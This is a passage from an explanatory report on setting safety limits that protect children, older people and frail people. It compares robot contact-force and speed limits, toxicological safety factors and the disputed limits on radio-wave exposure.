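European law requires manufacturers to consider vulnerable people but doesn't set numerical limits either. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires an assessment of the risks to vulnerable consumers, including children, older people and people with disabilities. If a more specific EU safety law also covers a product, the regulation applies only to risks that law doesn't cover.

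The Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, is the more specific law for robots. Under its ergonomic requirements, designers must allow for differences in operators' body size, strength and stamina. They must also adapt the protection against moving parts to machines that share a space with people.

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems classed as high-risk to consider, as part of risk management, whether a system is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. This duty does not yet bind robot makers. For AI built into products such as machinery, the Act originally set a start date of August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028 at the latest.

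These laws require a company to assess how its robot could harm a toddler, and inspectors can demand to see the assessment. Standards normally supply the details of how to meet the legal requirements. An annex to the draft of ISO 13482 matches its clauses to the Machinery Regulation's requirements, and a company that follows an officially listed standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. If the standard contains no contact limit for children, the company has to choose one itself.

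### Obeying the tightest limit

Place, group and personal limits can all apply to the same robot at the same time. The simplest way to combine them is to obey the lowest:

permitted speed = the lowest of the place limit, the limit for every group that may be present, and the limit of every person who may be present

This extends the "only tighten" rule for personal limits to places and groups. Employers already follow that rule when a worker has declared her pregnancy, because they must meet both her own limit and the limit for the fetus.

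Suppose a robot fetches and carries things in the home of an 82-year-old woman. (The numbers are invented.) Its default speed limit for homes is 50 cm/s. When a child may be present, the limit is 15 cm/s. The woman falls easily, so she and her doctor have chosen a personal limit of 30 cm/s.

| Situation | Limits that apply | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| She is alone, and the robot has ruled out a child | 50 and 30 cm/s | 30 cm/s |
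| Her grandson is visiting | 50, 30 and 15 cm/s | 15 cm/s |
| She is out, and only an adult visitor is there | 50 cm/s | 50 cm/s |
| Something is blocking the camera | 50, 30 and 15 cm/s | 15 cm/s |

The outcome in the last row depends on the words "may be present". The robot drops the child limit only when it has good evidence that no child is there, so it slows down when its camera is blocked. If the limit applied only after the robot had seen a child, a blocked camera would let it speed up.

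How much time this adds depends on how often the robot can rule out a child. With the woman at home, a six-metre trip takes 20 seconds at her personal limit and 40 seconds at the child limit. The average is 22 seconds if the robot can rule out a child on nine trips in ten, and 30 seconds if it can do so on only half.

The rule also makes some mistakes less dangerous. If the robot overlooks the grandson while his grandmother is in the room, her limit still holds it to 30 cm/s. If she is out and the robot mistakes him for an adult, it may move at 50 cm/s, more than three times the child limit. Whoever sets the default therefore has to consider what would happen if the robot hit a child at that speed.

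The robot should apply the rule separately to each kind of harm. If the grandson needs the lowest speed limit and his grandmother needs the lowest limit on pushing, the robot has to use both limits when they are in the room together. This combination is stricter than either of them would need alone.

A lower force limit isn't always safer. If the robot helps the woman out of bed, a limit chosen for a child could make it drop her, so that task also needs a minimum force. If that minimum is higher than the lowest limit that applies, the robot should not start the lift until the child has left the room.

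### Places where the classes mix

Separate limits for groups and places seem to fail in a hospital corridor. A porter who works beside the delivery robot every day may walk past it a few seconds before a visitor with a toddler, followed by a patient on crutches. The corridor is a workplace for the porter and a public place for the others.

Under the tightest-limit rule, the robot obeys the child limit because a child may be present. That limit also protects the patient only if her own limit is no lower. The drawback is that the robot moves slowly even when only porters are around. In a corridor that is open all day, tiers offer little advantage over a worst-case margin.

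Hospitals can recover some of the lost speed by controlling who enters an area. Radiation protection does this with locks and warning signs, and whether a room is in the stricter or looser class depends on who can get in. A hospital could give its robots a service corridor behind a badge-controlled door, or reserve a lift for them at night. The robots could then use the workers' limit there, provided they slowed down whenever the door failed to lock.

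This only works if workplaces are strictly defined. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft on rules common to both kinds of robot, defines an industrial environment as a workplace where the public is "excluded or restricted from access". The word "restricted" could cover a warehouse that admits school groups on Fridays. A robot there whose force limit assumes healthy adults should switch to the public limit before the children come in, because a sign at the entrance isn't enough to protect them.

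Homes are harder to divide into zones with separate limits, because few families will restrict who can enter each room. Cleaners and visiting nurses also work in homes, but their training doesn't make the resident less frail. A home robot would therefore need to use the public limit by default, even when a nurse is the only person beside it.

Even the public limit may be too loose for some places. Many people in a hospital corridor have just had surgery or are unsteady from medication, so a robot suitable for a shopping street could still knock them over. A regulator could set a stricter limit for hospitals and care homes. The robot could apply it based on the building's address, without identifying anyone.

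## How widely people vary, and whether standard safety factors cover it

How much stricter a regulator should make the robot limit for care homes depends on how far the most vulnerable people's thresholds lie below the typical person's.

Toxicologists have studied this spread more than anyone else, and they usually allow for it with a factor of 10.

### What a factor of 10 covers

Thresholds often follow an approximately log-normal distribution. The geometric standard deviation (GSD) then describes how widely people differ. About two-thirds of people have thresholds between the median divided by the GSD and the median multiplied by it. For example, if the median is 100 N and the GSD is 2, about two-thirds of people have thresholds between 50 N and 200 N.

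A limit at a tenth of the median lies ln(10) / ln(GSD) standard deviations below the middle of the bell curve. The factor fails to protect the share of people who fall below that point.

| GSD | People a factor of 10 fails to protect | Factor that protects all but 1 in 100 | Factor that protects all but 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Almost nobody | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 2.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
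| 2.7 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 22 |
| 5 | 1 in 13 | 42 | 145 |

A modest rise in the geometric standard deviation (GSD), from 2.1 to 2.7, makes the unprotected group ten times as large, so we need a fairly good estimate of the spread to judge whether a safety factor of 10 is enough.

### Replacing one safe dose with a stated risk

This estimate is implicit in a reference dose. With the probabilistic method in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects*, a regulator instead starts by choosing the share of people who may still suffer an effect, the size of that effect, and how confident to be in the answer. Weihsueh Chiu and Wout Slob developed the method alongside a project of the World Health Organization's International Programme on Chemical Safety (WHO/IPCS).

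One of their examples is a chemical that changes rats' body weight. They fitted curves to the animal data to find the dose that changes it by 5%. To convert this to a dose for the typical person, they multiplied it by (rat weight / human weight)^0.3, which is about 0.23 for a half-kilogram rat and a 70-kilogram person. They also allowed for the chance that people are more or less sensitive to this chemical than their size suggests, and then worked out the dose for the most sensitive 1% of people.

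Each step used a range of plausible values instead of a fixed factor. A computer drew values from these ranges ten million times and recorded the resulting doses.

| Quantity | 90% range (mg/kg per day) | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Dose that changes a rat's weight by 5% | 5.6 to 11 | 2 |
| Dose that does the same to the typical person | 0.53 to 5.5 | 10 |
| Dose that does the same to 1% of people | 0.031 to 1.4 | 45 |

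A cautious regulator would set the limit at 0.031, and could then be 95% confident that no more than 1% of people would suffer a weight change of 5% or more. The traditional method divides 5.6 by 100, which gives a limit of 0.056. That limit might well protect 99% of people too, but the regulator could be less confident that it would.

The last step widens the range so much because nobody knows how much people differ in their response to this chemical. More research could narrow the range. The method's main weakness is that it assumes an effect of a given size is equally harmful to everyone. Chiu and Slob point out that a 5% fall in the share of red cells in the blood may harm someone with anaemia but make no difference to a healthy person. A regulator who wants to protect people with anaemia would have to choose a smaller effect as well as a smaller share of people.

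*Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* describes a 2018 project in which Chiu and colleagues used the method to check existing limits for more than 600 chemicals. Reference doses with the same official status clearly don't give equal protection. Most carried a risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but some carried less than 1 in 10,000 and the highest risk was 62%. These are cautious estimates, made at 95% confidence, so the true risks are probably lower. The effects also differ in severity, and a high risk of a slight change in an organ's weight may matter less than a small risk of a birth defect.

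### How much people vary in their response to chemicals

The estimate of human variation uses 37 datasets on how people's bodies absorb and clear a substance, and 26 on how strongly their organs respond. For the typical chemical, the combined geometric standard deviation (GSD) is about 2.1. At that level of variation, the standard safety factor of 10, which began as a guess, fails to protect only about one person in 1,000.

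The safety factor needed to protect 99% of people varies widely between chemicals, though. According to the WHO/IPCS distribution, it is between 2.2 and 42 for 90% of chemicals. For about 27% of chemicals, a factor of 10 leaves more than one person in 100 unprotected. For the worst 5% of chemicals, it leaves at least one in 13 unprotected. A regulator with no human data on a chemical can't tell which group it belongs to.

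Researchers can't feasibly test drugs and pollutants on thousands of volunteers, so they have turned to cells. Abdo, Xia and colleagues (2015), in *Population-Based in Vitro Hazard and Concentration–Response Assessment of Chemicals*, used white blood cells from 1,086 people in nine populations. They exposed each person's cells to 179 chemicals at eight concentrations and measured how many survived after 40 hours. For each chemical, they compared the concentration that began to kill the median person's cells with the concentration that began to kill cells from the most sensitive 1% of people.

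Measurement errors can make people look more different than they are, so the team repeated some of the tests and subtracted the estimated effect of these errors. Thirty chemicals gave results too noisy to correct. For the other 149, the median ratio was 3.0, and 90% fell between 1.5 and 10.3. The few studies of living people gave a similar median of 3.1 for 34 chemicals, but with a longer upper tail, reaching 38.5.

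The standard factor of 10 includes a factor of 3.2 for differences in how strongly the body responds. Judging by these ratios, that allowance is about right for the median chemical and too small for nearly half of the chemicals. *A Population-Based Human In Vitro Approach to Quantify Inter-Individual Variability in Responses* (2022) found similar ratios, from about 3 to more than 10, in tests of single chemicals and mixtures on cells from 146 people.

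Abdo and colleagues also found that variation within a population was generally greater than variation between populations, so setting separate limits by ancestry would miss most of the variation.

*Informing 21st-Century Risk Assessments with 21st-Century Science* (2016) notes that the cell-line data reflect people's genes but not their age, diet or gut bacteria. White blood cells also can't stand in for the liver, which breaks down many chemicals. Researchers have begun to grow liver cells from the stem cells of different donors, but *A comparative transcriptomic dataset of hepatocytes* (2026) describes this work as underdeveloped because the cells are hard to produce.

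### Cases where the factor of 10 fell short

Illness, smoking and diet can make people far more sensitive than their genes alone would. *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility are considered in chemical risk assessment* (Varshavsky et al., 2023) gives examples of groups more than ten times as susceptible as other people.

| More susceptible group | Chemical and harm | Susceptibility compared with others |
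|---|---|---|
| Carriers of one gene for Wilson's disease, about 1% of people | Copper poisoning | More than 10 times |
| Smokers | Lung cancer from arsenic | 20 times |
| People with hepatitis | Liver cancer from aflatoxin, a mould poison | 10 to 30 times |
| Women who smoke and have little iodide in their bodies | Thyroid disruption from perchlorate | 20 to 100 times |

These examples show that a factor of 10 can fail badly, but not how often it does, because they came from a search for failures. Such ratios also often compare people's risks at the same dose. If smokers have 20 times the risk of other people, cutting their dose to one-twentieth would bring their risk down to that of other people at the original dose only if risk rises in proportion to dose. This is usually assumed for cancer but may be wrong for other harms.

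Studies of Chinese workers exposed to benzene, a solvent that damages the blood, showed that three gene variants could make people up to 20 times as susceptible. In response, California replaced the standard safety factor of 10 with 60, and its long-term limit for benzene in air is 70% lower than the EPA's.

Few chemicals have such good data, and even good data can conflict. For butadiene, a gas used to make synthetic rubber, *Strain and Sex Variability in Liver, Kidney and Lung Levels* (2025) reports that one chemical marker of exposure varied more than tenfold between people, while another varied about threefold. A regulator who relied on the first marker might raise the safety factor above 10, while one who relied on the second would keep it at 10.

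Most regulators still use the standard factor. The European Food Safety Authority's October 2026 update, *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026), kept the total of 100 for animal data, partly because regulators use it worldwide and changing it would need international agreement. It recommended that an international expert group re-examine the basis for that total and that the authority look into probabilistic methods. It also allows a factor below 10 for human data if the studies cover enough of the variation between people, for example by including both sexes, several life stages and people in poor health.

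*Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data* (2026) reports that the EPA hasn't formally adopted a probabilistic method for setting limits. The paper calculated a limit for HFPO-DA, an industrial "forever chemical", using both methods. The traditional method gave 0.001 mg/kg per day, and the probabilistic one gave half that. Lack of data is becoming a weaker reason not to run this comparison, since *Advancing quantitative hazard banding using expanded probabilistic reference doses* (2025) draws on a collection of probabilistic limits built from toxicity data on 10,145 substances.

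### Pain from robot contact

Healthy adults seem to differ less in their pain thresholds than in their response to many chemicals. In the formula fitted to the Magdeburg experiments, the force that hurts half of people is 99^α times the force that hurts only 1%, where α describes the spread of the curve.

| Contact | People tested | α | Median force ÷ force that hurts 1% | People in pain at a tenth of the median force |
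|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt blow over a nerve in the arm | 40 | 0.22 | 2.7 | 1 in 35,000 |
| Blunt blow to the back of the hand | 40 | 0.26 | 3.3 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Blunt blow to the forehead | 20 | 0.42 | 6.9 | 1 in 240 |
| Blunt squeeze of the temple | 19 | 0.56 | 13 | 1 in 60 |

The researchers fitted 96 such curves, for 24 parts of the body and four kinds of contact. The ratio in the fourth column is below 10 in 93 of them. (Where men and women differ, the ratio compares people of the same sex.) A tenth of the median force would therefore spare more than 99% of healthy adults in almost every case.

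A much smaller factor, 3.3, would be enough for the back of the hand. Dividing the median by 3.3 cuts the permitted speed to 30% of its previous value, and many tasks could still be done at that speed. The same level of protection for the temple would cut the speed to only 8%. An engineer can often keep a robot arm below the height of an adult's head, but the arm may then be level with a toddler's head.

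The temple figure is also very uncertain. By a standard approximation for errors in fitted curves, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 5 to 35, compared with about 2.4 to 4.5 for the back of the hand. Testing another hundred people at the temple might show that it needs little more caution than the forehead, or several times as much.

Estimates for extremely sensitive people depend on the shape of the curve as well as its width. The Magdeburg team chose a log-logistic curve, which has longer tails than a log-normal one, but data from forty volunteers can't show which is right. For the back of the hand, log-normal and log-logistic curves with the same standard deviation (of the logarithms) give similar factors for the most sensitive person in 100, about 3.0 and 3.3, but factors of 7.5 and 20 for the most sensitive person in 100,000.

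Chemical risk assessment has the same problem. *Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk* (2009) discusses a proposal to use these distributions to estimate risks as small as 1 in 100,000, although most studies can't measure risks that small. A robot committee could reasonably promise to protect 99% of healthy adults from pain, but a promise to protect 99.999% would depend mostly on which formula it chose.

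### When laboratories disagree

Differences between laboratories can matter as much as differences between people. The Magdeburg team repeated the Mainz pressure test on a control group of 11 people, using the same plunger shape and type of pressure-sensing film. They compared the pressures at which 90% of people would feel pain.

On average, the Mainz pressures were 2.8 times as high. They were almost seven times as high on the belly (335 N/cm² against 49), but slightly lower on the hip bone. The gap was widest on soft parts of the body, where pressure tends to spread out.

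The belly result is hard to reconcile with the Mainz team's own force readings. A pressure of 335 N/cm² spread evenly over just one square centimetre of the plunger would produce a force of 335 N, but the team reported 36 N. Korean researchers who tested 90 men with the same setup got results closer to Magdeburg's. Their pressures averaged about 1.2 times those estimated for men in the control group, though at single points they ranged from about half to almost twice the estimates.

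This suggests that the Mainz pressures, and the ISO limits taken from them, are too high. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the control group was tiny. The film also didn't cover the whole plunger, so the Magdeburg team filled the gaps by calculation. They started a computer simulation to check the result but didn't have the money to finish it.

A mistake of this size could cancel most of a safety factor. Averaged across the body, the most sensitive 1% of the control group felt pain at about a fifth of the median pressure. Suppose a committee set a limit by dividing the Mainz median by 5, to protect all but those people. If the Mainz readings were 2.8 times too high, only a factor of 1.8 would be left to cover differences between people, and about one person in six would feel pain at the limit instead of one in 100.

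For pressure limits, not knowing which laboratory's results are right is as big a problem as variation between people, and settling that question is the easiest way to improve the limit. For a blunt blow to the hand, variation among healthy adults is the bigger problem.

New studies don't necessarily fill the largest gap. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024) tested blows to the upper arm and thigh of 37 men aged 19 to 32. It included no women because too few applied, and the researchers excluded people with diabetes, high blood pressure, asthma and many other conditions. A study like this can help check an existing curve for young men, but not determine how far the curve should extend for anyone else.

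For cuts and broken bones, researchers often have no injury curve from human data to extend. Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, found no robot injury studies that had used edged objects on body parts free to recoil. They swung metal edges and points at pig feet, which resemble human hands, in 720 tests. Below 0.5 m/s, the skin stayed intact in most conditions, but a pointed tip cut it in 17% of tests when the foot had the weight of a heavier arm behind it. The results reflect differences between pig feet and between test conditions, and can't show how much more easily an 85-year-old's skin would tear than a 30-year-old's.

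### Age and car crashes

Real crashes involve people of every age, so they provide some of the evidence that volunteer tests can't. In Monfort and Mueller's pedestrian study, an extra 40 years of age raised the risk about as much as an extra 13 km/h of speed. That age difference would lower the speed at which the risk reaches 50% from 49 to 36 km/h, a factor of 1.4. The AAA Foundation's figures also give a factor of 1.4. The speed for a 10% risk would fall from 24 to 11 km/h, a factor of 2.2.

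Both factors are far below 10. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so the factors are about 2 and 5 when expressed as energy. A single cautious speed limit might work well if pedestrians differed only in age. But these are averages for an age group, and a 75-year-old with brittle bones may need a much lower speed than a healthy one.

Crash curves are also least reliable at the low speeds of pavement robots. A logistic curve through Monfort and Mueller's 10% and 50% points would give a 1.3% risk of serious injury at zero speed, where the real risk is close to zero. The curve describes ordinary crashes reasonably well, but we can't use it to decide whether a delivery robot should travel at 3 km/h or 6 km/h near an older person.

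### Children and frail people

The Mainz, Magdeburg and Korean pain data don't include children. Crash tests with a child-sized dummy give some idea of the risk to an average child, but they can't show how much children of the same age differ.

The WHO/IPCS distribution for chemicals comes mostly from drug trials in healthy adults, with a little data on children under six. Varshavsky and colleagues warn that it may therefore understate how much people vary, so even its upper figure of 42 isn't a worst case.

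For several air pollutants, California's health agency found that the way the body handles the chemical differs about tenfold between infants or children and adults. One reason is that some liver enzymes that break down chemicals reach only 30% to 50% of adult levels by a child's first birthday. Allowing another factor of about 3 for differences in how strongly organs respond gives a total factor of 30.

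Children aren't more sensitive than adults to everything. ICNIRP found that they aren't more sensitive to radio waves, for example. Their livers are also larger relative to body size, which helps them clear some chemicals faster. An extra safety factor for children is a sensible default when nobody has measured how their sensitivity differs from adults', but it will sometimes protect against a vulnerability they don't have.

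The effect of old age on how the body clears drugs is better documented. Some studies found that older people cleared certain drugs at half the usual rate. With regular doses, this roughly doubles the amount in the body, which is within the factor of 3.2 that toxicologists usually allow for such differences. An older person who also has liver disease could exceed that factor.

It may be possible to estimate how vulnerable frail people are without hurting any of them. *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* describes a study of cadmium, a metal that damages the kidneys. The researchers started with measurements of kidney function across the population, which already included older people and people with kidney disease. They then calculated how far cadmium would lower everyone's kidney function and how many more people would fall below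 the threshold for disease.

Robot researchers could use bone density to estimate roughly how many care-home residents would suffer a fracture at a given force. Hospitals already measure bone density in older patients, and laboratory tests on donated bones can link density to the force that breaks them. The estimate would still miss people whose bones are sound but who fall easily.

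## Which harm the limit should prevent, and whose evidence counts

An estimate of how many frail people would break a bone at a given force is useful only if the limit is meant to prevent fractures. ISO's committee based its contact limits on a much milder harm, the onset of pain. Many arguments about protecting vulnerable people are disagreements about which harm to prevent, or about how much proof to require before counting a harm.

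### Pain or injury

Pain is the mildest effect beyond discomfort that researchers can measure. The Magdeburg team therefore expected that pain-based limits would make robots slow, and questioned whether the extra protection justified the lost output. They suggested that future standards might add a slightly more severe endpoint, such as the onset of injury.

Their main evidence was the early finding that bruising or swelling begins at roughly three times the force at which pain begins. In the simple collision model, three times the force allows three times the speed. But when the team published its results in 2022, only one pilot study had looked for the onset of injury in several volunteers, and two members of the team had run it.

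The Mainz tests suggest that the ratio isn't three for everyone. Each press stopped when pain began, but repeated presses still bruised ten volunteers, so for them repetition lowered the ratio to about one.

Even if the ratio were exactly three for everyone, changing the endpoint might not let robots move much faster. Tripling every force on the Magdeburg curve for a blunt blow to the back of the hand gives a rough curve for bruises. The speeds below are for the earlier robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kg.

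| What the committee accepts | Force | Speed if the hand can move |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of people feel pain | 252 N | 1.22 m/s |
| 5% of people bruise | 267 N | 1.29 m/s |
| 1% of people bruise | 174 N | 0.84 m/s |

A committee that accepts pain in three out of four people would be unlikely to accept bruises in that many. If it accepted bruises in one person in 20, the robot could move only about 6% faster than under the pain limit, and at one person in 100 the robot would have to slow down by about 30%.

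On the same assumption, contact at the pain limit would bruise about 4% of healthy adults, although ISO/TS 15066 rules out even slight injuries. Someone who feels pain at 60 N would bruise at 180 N, well below the limit. A robot maker who bases the limit on injury instead of pain therefore also has to choose a new percentile, and most of the promised speed depends on which percentile they choose.

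### The most pain that volunteers would bear

Han and colleagues tested 40 young men in Korea well beyond the onset of pain. An operator turned a hand wheel to press a probe slowly against 29 points on the body. Each volunteer signalled when the pressure first became painful, and the operator kept turning until the volunteer could bear no more. The researchers had told the men that they would reach this limit when the pain became hard to endure or felt as if it might lead to injury.

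The table gives the third quartile of the men's readings at five of the points, next to ISO's limit for a slow squeeze.

| Body part | First pain | Most pain they would bear | ISO limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 111 N | 413 N | 130 N |
| Back of the non-dominant hand | 96 N | 460 N | 140 N |
| Forearm bone | 51 N | 315 N | 160 N |
| Pelvic bone | 67 N | 178 N | 180 N |
| Kneecap | 136 N | 323 N | 220 N |

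Across all 29 points, the second figure was between 2.4 and 6.1 times the first, with a median of 4.3. For the same 10 kg arm and a trapped hand, using the second figure instead of the first would raise the permitted speed from 11 cm/s to 53 cm/s.

Han and colleagues argue that limits based on the most pain a person can bear would make robots more productive at little extra risk. They photographed the men's skin at least a day after the tests and found redness or bruising in only a few of them. A specialist judged that none of them needed hospital treatment. Most of the men still had some pain at the base of the neck and on the breastbone, but only when someone pressed there.

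These results support a higher limit less strongly than they seem to. At the third quartile, three quarters of the men had reached the most force they could bear. If a robot squeezed every hand with 460 N, most of these men would receive more force than they did in the experiment, so the mild bruises are little evidence of how that force would affect them. The volunteers could also stop the pressure, which a worker trapped against a table can't do.

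The injury record isn't entirely clear either. The paper reports no skin reaction of grade 3 or worse, but two of its three example photographs are labeled grade 3, which includes severe redness and purple bleeding under the skin.

The readings also cast doubt on the complaint that today's limits are too strict. ISO's force limit was higher than the third quartile for first pain at every point except a fingertip. At the pelvic bone, it was slightly higher than the third quartile for unbearable pain, so according to these data, a robot that obeys the standard could already squeeze most young men's hips harder than they could bear.

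### When pain and injury come apart

Han and colleagues suggest using the higher limit outside factories too, but nobody knows whether the gap between pain and injury is as wide for the people a robot would meet there. Their study excluded men with diabetes, high blood pressure, metal implants and many other conditions, and it tested only slow squeezes.

The gap between the force that causes pain and the force that causes injury could be much narrower in old age. In the other Korean tests, men over 30 felt pain at higher forces than younger men did. If that trend continues into old age, the force needed to cause pain rises while thinner skin and weaker bones reduce the force needed to cause injury.

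Some people can't report pain. Diabetes can damage the nerves in the feet and hands so badly that a person doesn't notice a wound. Someone with advanced dementia may feel pain but be unable to say so, and a baby can cry but can't press a stop button. Pain also doesn't protect these people as it protects a healthy worker, who shouts or pulls away when a hand is caught and may end the contact before it does damage. Where people may be unable to react, the robot has to detect the contact and release them by itself.

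A pain limit therefore also provides a hidden safety margin. If healthy adults bruise at three times the force that hurts them, a limit at the onset of pain also protects people who bruise at about a third of the force that bruises a healthy adult. Raising the limit to the onset of bruising in healthy adults removes that margin for everyone. A maker could still raise it in a factory, where it knows roughly who is present, once someone has measured injury thresholds properly. In a care home, raising it would remove the only margin that residents have.

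### When an effect of radio waves counts as harm

The dispute over radio waves is mainly about proof. ICNIRP bases its limits on heating, and the dose needed to produce it isn't very controversial. *Electromagnetic Field Exposure Assessment and Mitigation Strategies for Wireless Power Transfer Systems* (2025), for example, puts the absorption that warms the body's core by 1°C at about 4 to 6 W/kg. Critics believe other harms begin far below that level.

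ICNIRP counts an effect only if it considers the effect substantiated, meaning that independent researchers have confirmed it in good enough studies and it is consistent with current scientific understanding. The effect must also be harmful, since many aren't. *NIH's Characterizing Interactions between Biology and Electromagnetic Radiation* (2026), a funding notice from the US National Institutes of Health, describes growing evidence that weak fields of several kinds can alter inflammation, blood flow and cell repair. Doctors use some of these effects to treat patients. NIH also asks researchers to look for adverse effects, so the notice supports neither side's limit.

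According to ICNIRP, nobody has shown a health benefit from precautions beyond its limits. GSMA (2026), the trade association of mobile phone operators, quotes ICNIRP as saying that exposure below the heating threshold has been "studied extensively without demonstrating adverse health effects".

Some governments take precautions anyway. India has limited phones to 1.6 W/kg since 2013, compared with ICNIRP's 2 W/kg for the head and torso, according to *5G/6G mobile telephone technology, methodical progress, pertinent health protection, and artificial intelligence*. A study of several European countries found that background exposure was lowest where the rules were strictest, as in Switzerland, Belgium and Italy. NIHR ARC West (2025), a British health research body, helped to publicise the study.

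Precaution can therefore lower exposure, but it improves health only if the disputed harms are real. It may also leave out the largest source of exposure, people's own phones. Downloading large files on a phone raised a person's exposure to between 2 and 20 times the background level. Phones also transmit at higher power when the signal is weak, so a rule that reduced the number of masts could raise phone users' exposure.

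### The critics' case

The International Commission on the Biological Effects of Electromagnetic Fields (ICBE-EMF), a group of scientists who oppose ICNIRP's approach, issued a 23-page statement on 9 September 2026 calling for stronger protection of children. It cites more than 100 published studies of effects at exposures that US regulators permit, according to *Natural News' Scientists Say Children Need Greater Protection From Wireless Radiation* (2026). (Natural News has often published false health claims, so its account needs caution.)

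The Environmental Working Group, the advocacy organisation that reviewed the EPA's pesticide decisions, has proposed numerical limits. In 2021 its scientists derived them from long-term experiments on rats using a benchmark dose, the method behind the EPA's limit for toluene. Microwave News, a newsletter on radiation and health, quotes their limits for the whole body.

| | Adults | Young children |
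|---|---|---|
| ICNIRP's limit for the public | 80 mW/kg | 80 mW/kg |
| Environmental Working Group's proposal | 2 to 4 mW/kg | 0.2 to 0.4 mW/kg |

*EWG's Guide to Safer Cell Phone Use* tells parents that children's limits should be 200 to 400 times lower than the federal limit. Only a factor of 10 is for children's greater vulnerability. The remaining factor of 20 to 40 applies to healthy adults too, and comes from the choice of which animal experiments count as evidence of harm and the safety factors applied to them. Someone who rejected the rat results but accepted the extra factor for children would set the children's limit at 8 mW/kg, at least 20 times EWG's figure.

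James Lin, a former ICNIRP member, wrote in 2023 that the data on millimetre waves, which some newer networks use, were too poor for a confident judgement. His criticism is narrower than the claim that ordinary phone signals cause disease, and it is harder to dismiss because a shortage of studies can't show that an exposure is safe.

### Who wrote the evidence

A rule that requires independent confirmation depends on who counts as independent. Nordhagen and Flydal (2022), in *Self-referencing authorships behind the ICNIRP 2020 radiation protection guidelines*, examined who wrote all 158 works that ICNIRP cited in its guidelines. They set aside 52 technical documents on subjects such as sweating and computer modelling. Of the other 106, they found that 91 came from a single network of co-authors connected to ICNIRP's members, with 17 researchers at its core.

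They also looked at the seven literature reviews that ICNIRP relied on most. ICNIRP authors had served on the committees behind all of them. ICNIRP described one, a 2014 draft for the World Health Organization (WHO), as independent, but five of the six people in the draft's core group belonged to ICNIRP and three went on to write the guidelines. The WHO never published a final version of the draft.

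This is good evidence that ICNIRP overstated the independence of its sources, but weaker evidence that the limits are wrong. Specialists in a small field often write papers together, and a network that includes co-authors' co-authors grows quickly. Nordhagen and Flydal assume that an ICNIRP member can't be expected to support the opposing view in a joint paper, but they don't re-examine any experiment for such bias. They also rely on the claim that most published papers find effects below the heating threshold, but counting papers gives a poor study the same weight as a good one.

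ICNIRP answers charges of bias by pointing out that its members may not work for industry and must publish their interests. These rules address financial conflicts of interest, but not Nordhagen and Flydal's complaint that a small group reviews its own work.

*RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields* (Pappas, 2026) describes 12 systematic reviews, commissioned by the WHO, that have since covered much of the same ground. The reviews found that exposure within existing safety limits had little or no effect on the risk of cancers such as glioma, a brain tumour, and they found little or no evidence that it causes symptoms. Results on fertility and cell damage in laboratory animals varied widely. One of the scientists involved, Ken Karipidis, is also a member of ICNIRP, so critics can raise the same objection again.

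The animal cancer review is the least reassuring of the set. Its strongest evidence of harm was for one kind of heart tumour and one kind of brain tumour. *NCRP's Get the facts*, from the US radiation protection council, describes the findings for these tumours as mixed and hard to apply to people, partly because the animals' whole bodies were exposed, which isn't how people use phones. The council gives more weight to large studies that found no increase in brain tumours after following phone users for years, including Danish phone subscribers and a million British women.

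Those studies followed adults, and the newest laboratory tests have a similar gap. According to the European Commission, French researchers exposed 31 healthy volunteers to a 5G signal for 26 minutes and saw no measurable effect on heart function, stress, skin temperature or brain activity. Like the robot pain tests, these results are mainly evidence about healthy adults.

The robot limits depend on an even smaller circle of researchers. The largest volunteer studies come from Mainz, Magdeburg and Korea. Insurers who pay for workplace injuries funded the Magdeburg study, and two of Han's co-authors worked for the company Safetics. The Mainz pressures might be almost three times too high, which became clear only when a second laboratory repeated the test. Researchers' interests are worth knowing, but they would not have revealed this possible error. A robot maker who relies on a published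 threshold should therefore first check whether anyone else has reproduced it.

### Children and the body's share of the signal

ICNIRP's basic limit applies to the power the body absorbs, while its reference level applies to the field around the person, which inspectors measure. As with the small worker described earlier, a child might exceed the basic limit in a field that meets the reference level.

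In October 2026, *EHN's European Union study finds children absorb more wireless radiation than adults* covered 550 computer simulations of child and adult bodies at 15 frequencies used in 5G or planned for 6G. Below 6 gigahertz, the child models absorbed more power per kilogram over the whole body than the adult models. A child can absorb more than an adult and still be within the basic limit, so this finding alone doesn't establish that any child exceeded it.

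An earlier study of child models, *Assessment of induced SAR in children* (2010), found that local absorption stayed within the limit in every scenario, but suggested that the reference levels might need fine tuning.

If a child standing in a field at the reference level absorbed 40% more than the basic limit, the child would absorb 0.11 W/kg, only about a thirty-sixth of the 4 W/kg that ICNIRP treats as harmful. If heating is the only harm, the excess is a flaw in how field strength is converted to absorption in the body, and regulators could correct it without much urgency. If harm begins at the Environmental Working Group's levels, the child and every adult nearby would be far over a safe dose. The simulations measure absorption rather than harm, so they can't show which view is right.

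Robot makers face the same problem when they convert a force limit into a speed limit, because a child's arm has a different mass and stiffness from an adult's. A maker should check how much force the robot would exert on a child at the permitted speed, whichever harm the limit is meant to prevent.

### The American request for evidence

The US government has reopened the question of whether phone radiation harms health. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration removed web pages with what a spokesperson called old conclusions about phone radiation, and the health department planned a new study (HealthDay, *HHS Announces New Study of Cellphone Radiation and Health*, 2026). The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has linked phone use to cancer and neurological damage.

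On 17 September, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) asked experts and the public for evidence on the possible health effects of electromagnetic fields, including stories from people who believe that phones, Wi-Fi or wearable devices have harmed them. *Washington State Department of Health's Federal Rulemaking* lists 21 October as the closing date.

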